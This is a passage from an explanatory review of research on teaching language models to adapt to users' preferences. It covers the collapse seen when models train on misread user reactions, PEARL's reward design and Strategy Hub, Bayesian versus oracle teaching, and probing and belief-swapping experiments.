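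Retail customers expressed approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, so their approval was good evidence of success. An assistant that learned these rates for each type of customer could give less weight to approval from airline customers, but it would need some conversations with known outcomes to learn them.

The success rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter models that learned from customers' reactions fell from 23% of exam tasks to 4%. For those that learned from true outcomes, it fell to 13%. Nearly three quarters of the latter models' correct examples came from airline tasks, where their success rate rose from 28% to 35%, but they got worse at telecom tasks, which they never practised. With only three runs per condition, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The gap on airline tasks was much clearer, with a success rate of 2% for models that learned from reactions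 and 35% for those that learned from outcomes.

Across the 97 two-week shop runs in which the model learned at least once, runs with a higher share of failures among their training examples tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Excluding the runs judged by true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61. The relationship is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures to train on.

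The first night is better evidence, because every model started from about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader learned from a failure that night, and six of them ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that run never accepted any example. Kongsilp did not assign the failures at random, but their timing makes it likely that they caused the collapses.

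It is unclear how much of this applies to leading models. The models studied had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may judge their own work better. An assistant that learns by writing notes, with its weights fixed, can also correct an error more easily than one that learns by retraining. But larger models may still misread people. Qwen3-32B, which labelled the reader's training data, mistook about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks for approval, even though it had written them itself.

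Kongsilp's users were all simulated, and real people may be more or less polite. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used the reactions in two large collections of real conversations. Training on both what users said and whether they seemed satisfied improved models' answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

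## Training models to learn across rounds

Kongsilp's models changed their weights to suit one user, and a few bad examples could ruin them. A developer can instead train a model on many simulated users before release, so that it gets better at learning from new users without further changes to its weights. In PEARL, Li and colleagues had a model practise whole trajectories and rewarded it for good decisions and for using its memory. Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate an ideal learner, a method called Bayesian teaching.

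### The Strategy Hub

PEARL stands for Preference Evolving Agent with Reinforcement Learning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way, one of the weaker models in their calendar test.

The model has an external memory, the Strategy Hub, which holds up to ten statements about how to make decisions for the current user. Each statement is at most 350 characters long. For the user James Carter, one entry might be "Time-critical lab work comes before routine meetings".

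In each round, the agent receives the clashing events, the background information and the recent history. It can then take several turns, and on each one it can list the strategies, update them or choose an event. Choosing an event ends the round. The prompt's instructions are to list the strategies first, compare them with the user's past decisions, and rewrite them if they are missing or unhelpful.

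The hub separates inferring what the user wants from applying it to a new conflict. It can also preserve lessons from decisions that are no longer in the history window. But like other written summaries, it doesn't necessarily record how strong the evidence is.

Li and colleagues write that the hub is reset to an empty list at each round, but also that its contents carry over between rounds. Their published algorithm empties it only once, at the start of the trajectory, and this is probably what they did. If they had emptied it every round, the hub could only have stored notes for a single decision and would not have worked as a memory across rounds.

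### Four rewards with shifting weights

A program gives the agent four scores in each round t of an N-round trajectory. It uses the benchmark's own measure, ORD, for ranking.

| Reward | Score | Weight in round t |
|---|---|---|
| Format (f) | 1 if the output is valid, otherwise 0 | Fixed (λ₁) |
| Decision (d) | 1 if the agent accepts the user's choice, otherwise 0 | Fixed (λ₂) |
| Ranking (k) | ORD: 1 if the agent ranks the user's choice first, 0 if last | 0.5 × t/N |
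| Hub use (h) | 1 if the agent makes a valid use of the hub, otherwise 0 | 0.5 × (1 − t/N) |

The reward for the round is the weighted sum:

r(t) = λ₁f + λ₂d + 0.5(t/N)k + 0.5(1 − t/N)h

Li and colleagues shifted the weights because an agent knows little about the user at first. Its most useful task then is to collect and record evidence, even if many of its decisions are wrong. Later it should have a good set of strategies, so the reward shifts towards ranking the events well.

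Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 and Carter's five-event clash comes up in a trajectory of 20 rounds. The table shows what an agent would earn if it ranked the calibration first and accepted it, or ranked it second and accepted the planning meeting.

| Agent's behaviour | Reward in round 5 | Reward in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the hub, right choice | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Skips the hub, right choice | 2.13 | 2.38 |
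| Uses the hub, right event ranked second | 1.47 | 1.41 |
| Skips the hub, right event ranked second | 1.09 | 1.28 |

Using the hub is worth 0.375 in round 5, 0.125 in round 15 and nothing in the last round. With these weights, making the right decision always matters more than using the hub.

The hub reward does not depend on what the agent writes, so an agent could earn it with useless notes. Mehri and colleagues used the same kind of reinforcement learning to train an assistant to write notes after each session, but rewarded the content of the notes. A language model judged how fully the notes covered the moments when the user had insisted on a preference, and whether the notes contained anything made up. PEARL rewards good notes only indirectly, when they lead to better decisions later.

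### Comparing attempts at the same round

That indirect reward works through the return-to-go, the total reward from the current round to the end of the trajectory. For attempt i at round t, it is

G(t, i) = r(t, i) + γ r(t+1, i) + γ² r(t+2, i) + … + γ^(N−t) r(N, i)

where γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. If a note written in round 3 leads to better decisions in rounds 8 and 14, those decisions raise the return-to-go in round 3.

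PEARL makes eight attempts at each training trajectory and compares them at each round position. If m(t) is the average return-to-go of the attempts at round t and s(t) is their standard deviation, the advantage of attempt i is

A(t, i) = [G(t, i) − m(t)] / s(t)

Training uses a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It raises the probability of what the model wrote in rounds with a positive advantage, lowers it for rounds with a negative advantage, and limits how far one update can move the model.

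To see why the rounds need separate averages, take four attempts with no discount.

| Attempt | Return-to-go, round 1 | Advantage, round 1 | Return-to-go, round 18 | Advantage, round 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | +1.34 | 7 | +1 |
| 2 | 40 | −0.45 | 7 | +1 |
| 3 | 42 | +0.45 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 38 | −1.34 | 5 | −1 |

The averages are 41 in round 1 and 6 in round 18 only because more rounds lie ahead of round 1. Using a separate average for each round means training can discourage what attempt 2 did in round 1 and encourage what it did in round 18. If both rounds shared one average, every action in round 1 would look good and every action in round 18 bad.

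The comparison is also reasonably fair because the history lists the user's decisions, not the agent's. At a given round, all the attempts face the same clash with the same history and differ only in what the agent has written in its hub.

Li and colleagues trained on 20-round trajectories because using 104 rounds made training unstable and too slow. Training took about 40 GPU hours. They then tested the model on the full 104 rounds.

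### How much PEARL improved

They compared PEARL with the untrained model, the untrained model with a hub, and a model trained by supervised learning to imitate the users' choices. The supervised model had no hub, and its training examples were separate decisions, each with its own history.

The last two columns are estimates that assume the error rate changed linearly over the year. If E is the average error rate and R the Error Reduction Rate, the first-quarter error rate is then 2E/(2 − R).

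| Qwen3-4B | Average error | Error Reduction Rate | Estimated error, first quarter | Estimated error, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.45 | −0.029 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Untrained, with hub | 0.41 | 0.048 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Supervised training | 0.27 | 0.325 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| PEARL | 0.12 | 0.761 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

PEARL made about five mistakes in the first 26 decisions and about one in the last 26. The standard error of its reduction rate is about 0.07, by the same rough calculation as for the untrained models, so the drop is much too large to be luck.

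The hub barely helped a model that had not been trained with it. It lowered the average error by four points, slightly less than two standard errors, and the reduction rate stayed close to zero.

PEARL already had much of its advantage in the first quarter, when its estimated error was 0.19, against 0.44 for the untrained model. That estimate assumes the error changed in a straight line, which is only a guess. As long as the error never rose, the first-quarter figure would be between 0.15 and 0.28. Some of this early advantage may come from training on similar users, and some from learning each user's priorities within a few rounds, but a quarterly average can't separate the two.

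The supervised model probably learned to make some use of the past decisions in its prompt, without a hub and without practising whole trajectories. Its error fell by about a third over the year, which is twice the best reduction rate of any off-the-shelf model and about three standard errors from zero. Li and colleagues describe this kind of training as teaching static rules for making decisions, but a static rule would make as many mistakes at the end of the year as at the beginning, unless the clashes got easier.

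### Missing comparisons

Unlike the supervised model, PEARL had a hub, could take several turns, practised whole trajectories and learned from rewards. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is necessary for adapting to preferences, but they did not test supervised training with a hub or reinforcement learning without one. They also did not compare the shifting reward weights with constant ones, so it is unclear how much the reward schedule contributed, if at all. They could easily have tested how much the trained model relied on its hub by emptying it halfway through the year.

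The possible overlap between training and test users is more serious here than in most tasks, because each calendar prompt contains names and an organization chart. The model could have recognized any test user who also appeared in training. The fall in error during the year therefore remains better evidence of learning from feedback than the low average error.

The improvement also continued far beyond the 20 rounds the model was trained on. But the same program generated every test user. Li and colleagues did not test PEARL on another kind of decision, or on users whose priorities were unrelated to their roles.

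### Imitating an ideal learner's guesses

The supervised model in the calendar study learned from correct answers. Qiu and colleagues compared this approach, which they call oracle teaching, with training on examples that contain mistakes.

The researchers generated ten five-round conversations with each of the 624 simulated users in their flight task, 6,240 in all. For oracle teaching, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. For Bayesian teaching, it recommended the ideal learner's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. They then fine-tuned three small models to reproduce the assistant's replies.

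| Model | Training | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% |
| | Correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| | Ideal learner's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 36% | 38% |
| | Correct answers | 48% | 62% |
| | Ideal learner's guesses | 57% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 37% |
| | Correct answers | 43% | 53% |
| | Ideal learner's guesses | 55% | 68% |
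| Ideal learner | | 58% | 81% |

Models trained with Bayesian teaching were almost as accurate as the ideal learner after one choice and kept improving. Gemma's error fell by 44% between the first round and the fifth, compared with 22% after oracle teaching and 55% for the ideal learner.

Educated guesses are better teaching material than correct answers, and van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) suggest in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that this is because the guesses teach a model to stay uncertain and to revise its beliefs. In the four-type example, the ideal learner responds to the first choice by recommending the event that A and D share, although it has only a 42.5% chance of being right, compared with 40.3% for B's favourite. In a large set of training conversations with this history, the correct answer would be the shared event in 42.5% of them and something else in the rest,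 while the ideal learner's guess would be the shared event every time.

A model that imitates correct answers could work out these percentages from enough conversations and then make the same recommendation as the ideal learner, but it would need a great many conversations to distinguish 42.5% from 40.3%. The ideal learner has already calculated the percentages, so each of its guesses shows the model what to recommend given the evidence so far.

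If that were the whole explanation, oracle teaching should catch up as the number of conversations grows. Qiu and colleagues found no significant improvement with more conversations, which is some evidence that the explanation is incomplete, though they may not have used enough conversations to see the effect.

The researchers did rule out two other explanations. Mistakes in the training examples might have helped by keeping the model from memorizing the examples, so the researchers replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones. Gemma trained on these examples reached only 45%. The ideal learner's prior matched the simulated users exactly, so training on its answers might have given Gemma a useful assumption about those users. But Gemma still reached 71% when the ideal learner started from Gemma's own prior, and 66% when it started from a prior that was roughly the opposite of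 Gemma's.

Learning to infer a user's preferences did not fully teach Gemma to act on them. In another variant, the researchers trained Gemma to state the ideal learner's estimate of the preferences, but not to recommend flights. A program that used these statements chose the right flight 79% of the time, while Gemma's own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. When Gemma was trained on both tasks, its own recommendations were right 78% of the time.

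### Transfer to hotels and shopping

The test used the same 624 users as the training, with new sets of flights. Reusing users is less of a problem here than in the calendar study because the prompt contains no information about who the user is, so a model can recognize a user only from their choices. Still, the model had practised with every possible combination of preferences on those four features, so tests on other tasks are important.

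Qiu and colleagues gave the flight-trained models two new tasks. The first was to recommend hotels that differed in price, rating, amenities and distance from the centre. The second was to recommend real products to simulated shoppers with goals such as a machine-washable shirt or a twin bed with drawers. The shoppers had too many possible preferences to build an exact ideal learner, so the researchers used models trained directly on the shopping task as the upper reference point.

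| Task and model | Untrained | Trained on correct flight answers | Trained on ideal learner's flight guesses | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

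(All figures are for the fifth round. The reference is the ideal learner for hotels and the directly trained model for shopping.)

Bayesian teaching gave the best transfer in every row, although its lead over oracle teaching was not significant for Qwen in the shopping task. But the skill transferred only partly, since the training closed 89% of the gap between the untrained Gemma and the ideal learner on flights and 66% on hotels. The hotel task is an easy test of transfer because it has the same structure as the flight task with different labels. Van Steenkiste and Linzen write that the learned skills "were not task-specific", which is too strong given this drop.

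The shopping results are more encouraging than the final scores suggest, because the flight-trained Gemma learned about each shopper as quickly as the shopping-trained model did. The flight-trained model went from 59% correct after one round to 73% after five, and the shopping-trained model went from 76% to 84%, so both cut their error rate by about a third. The shopping-trained model finished ahead mainly because it started ahead, presumably from knowing more about products and shoppers.

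### What changes inside the model

A model could imitate the ideal learner's recommendations without forming similar beliefs. In October 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, focusing on Gemma.

After Bayesian teaching, the model made the same recommendation as the ideal learner in 84% of cases, compared with 69% after oracle teaching. The untrained model matched the ideal learner about a third of the time, which is chance level. Reordering the earlier rounds did not significantly change how often either trained model agreed with the ideal learner, as Bayes' rule requires.

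The oracle-taught model's mistakes were also a little more random. When the Bayesian-taught model chose differently from the ideal learner, it gave an average probability of 52% to the ideal learner's second choice and 17% to its last. The oracle-taught model's averages were 48% and 26%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also found the trained models more decisive than the ideal learner. The Bayesian-taught model gave its recommended flight an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the ideal learner. This comparison makes the model look more overconfident than it is, because the 0.46 comes from a formula that converts differences in expected utility into probabilities and depends on an arbitrary setting. The ideal learner's recommendation is right 81% of the time. The Bayesian-taught model's 0.74 is close to its accuracy of 76%, while the oracle-taught model gave its choices an average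 probability of 0.72 but was right only 61% of the time.

The researchers then used linear probes to look for beliefs inside the models. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to predict one thing, here the ideal learner's belief about the user, from the numbers that a layer of the model computes. From about layer 15 of Gemma's 42, the probes worked well on both trained models. After four rounds, the KL divergence from the ideal learner's belief had fallen to 0.25 with Bayesian teaching and 0.40 with oracle teaching, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for a uniform guess, depending on the feature. The probes recovered almost none of this belief from the untrained model, so they were not doing the inference themselves.

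### Swapping beliefs

A belief that can be read from a model's internal activity may still not affect its decision. To test this, Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the belief and checked whether the recommendation changed too. They averaged the model's internal activity over the 500 training cases with the strongest evidence of a given preference, such as a preference for long flights. They then mixed this average into the model's activity on a new case, at 33 positions in the text and across eight layers.

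If the model uses its belief properly, this edit should change its recommendation exactly when the same change of belief would change the ideal learner's. The score is the average of how often the model switched to the right flight when it should have and how often it kept its recommendation when it should have. A model that never switches therefore scores 0.5.

| Model receiving the edit | Source of the inserted belief | Score |
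|---|---|---|
| Bayesian-taught | Itself | 0.77 |
| Bayesian-taught | Oracle-taught model | 0.61 |
| Oracle-taught | Bayesian-taught model | 0.61 |
| Oracle-taught | Itself | 0.52 |

Inserting a random pattern of the same strength barely changed the recommendations, so the effect came from the content of the belief, and the Bayesian-taught model used its belief to some extent. Inserting that model's beliefs into the oracle-taught model also improved the oracle-taught model's score, but not to the Bayesian-taught model's level, so the two models also differ in how they turn a belief into a choice. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian-taught model, because the researchers chose the layers and positions that worked best for it.

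A calculation outside the model supports this result. The researchers applied the ideal learner's decision rule to the beliefs they had read from each model. For the Bayesian-taught model, agreement with the ideal learner rose from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using nearly everything the probes could find. For the oracle-taught model, it rose from 69% to 78%. About half of the oracle-taught model's shortfall relative to the Bayesian-taught model therefore came from poor use of its beliefs, and the other half from worse beliefs.

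These results are weaker for other models. Swapping beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. Even the Bayesian-taught version of Qwen would have gained seven points from a better decision rule. All the evidence comes from one highly structured task.

A Bayesian learner can either keep a running belief or reread all the evidence at the end. The researchers blocked the connections inside Gemma that one route or the other would need. Agreement with the ideal learner fell from 84% to 68% when only the connections for rereading remained, and to 56% when only those for a running belief remained. Neither route alone explains how the model works, but it seems to depend more on rereading the earlier rounds. Bayesian teaching may therefore help less when an agent's external memory keeps only a summary of those rounds. PEARL trains a model to keep and revise such a summary.

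### What each method requires

Bayesian teaching requires an ideal learner, so someone has to list the possible preferences and specify how they lead to choices. For flights, this took four features with five possible weights each. PEARL requires only clashes with known right answers, because its rewards don't depend on what the user believes or values. That makes PEARL easier to apply to messy decisions, but a reward that marks a choice as wrong gives the model less information than the ideal learner's guess, which shows what would have been reasonable given the evidence so far.

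| | PEARL | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Simulated trajectories with right answers | Conversations with an ideal learner |
| Model of how users choose | Not needed for training | Needed |
| Approximate computing cost | 40 GPU hours | 4 GPU hours per model |
| Memory during the task | Recent decisions and the hub | All previous rounds in the prompt |
| Test of learning | 104 rounds | Five rounds |
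| Transfer to other tasks | Not tested | Hotels and shopping |
| Real people's choices | Not tested | 500 people choosing flights |

A model can learn well from a teacher that only approximates the ideal learner. In the film task of Li, Chang and Garcia, the eight preference weights were continuous, and the exact posterior could not be computed. Their teacher represented its belief with a separate bell curve for each weight and estimated the rest by random sampling. The student trained on it recommended the favourite film almost as often as the teacher did. The researchers also kept the test users' preferences out of the training data. It is unclear whether PEARL or the main flight experiment did the same.

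Someone could build a teacher of this kind for the calendar test, since the generating program already contains the principles, their weights and the event details that trigger them. This would combine the two methods and supply the missing estimate of the best achievable error.

A developer can also keep training a model on a single user after release. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) used users' replies to update a model's weights during use. The model's win rate rose from parity to over 85% after 50 interactions. In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn over 1,500 interactions without losing the earlier ones. Training was far more stable than in the Kongsilp runs that collapsed, but it adapts the model to one person, whereas PEARL and Bayesian teaching aim to produce a model that can adapt to anyone.

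It is also unclear how much the strongest current models would gain from either method. PEARL and Bayesian teaching both used small models released in 2024 or 2025. Filbry and colleagues found near-exact updates in newer reasoning models and argue that systems that do much of the probability calculation for the model may no longer be necessary. For a task like choosing flights, such models may need no special training. The calendar task is a better case for training because the model has to form the hypotheses itself.

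### Evidence from real people

Li and colleagues tested PEARL only on simulated office workers. Qiu and colleagues had models predict the choices of 500 human participants, who first rated their own preferences and then chose from three flights in each of five rounds.

The untrained models did well after a single choice but did not improve with more choices. Many people want cheap flights, so general assumptions helped the models a lot. The trained models improved from round to round, and Bayesian teaching was consistently better than oracle teaching. However, Bayesian teaching beat the untrained model in only some of the three model families.

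Participants' inconsistent choices hid part of the benefit of Bayesian teaching. They chose the flight that best fitted their stated preferences only 60% of the time, although they had been asked to be consistent. When the researchers scored the models on what each person should have chosen according to those preferences, the Bayesian-taught Gemma had the highest accuracy by the end. The untrained Gemma was the most accurate at the start but got worse as it saw more of the person's choices.

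That early lead suggests that the training weakened the models' sensible assumptions about real travellers. The simulated users were as likely to want expensive flights as cheap ones, so nothing in the training reinforced those assumptions. A teacher whose prior came from survey data might preserve them.

The participants made their choices in a questionnaire and never saw the models' recommendations. The models received full feedback after every choice. Neither method has yet produced an assistant that improves over weeks of real decisions for the same person, whose reactions may be vague or polite. Both methods trained models only on users whose preferences stayed the same, so the models got no practice in detecting when old evidence is outdated.
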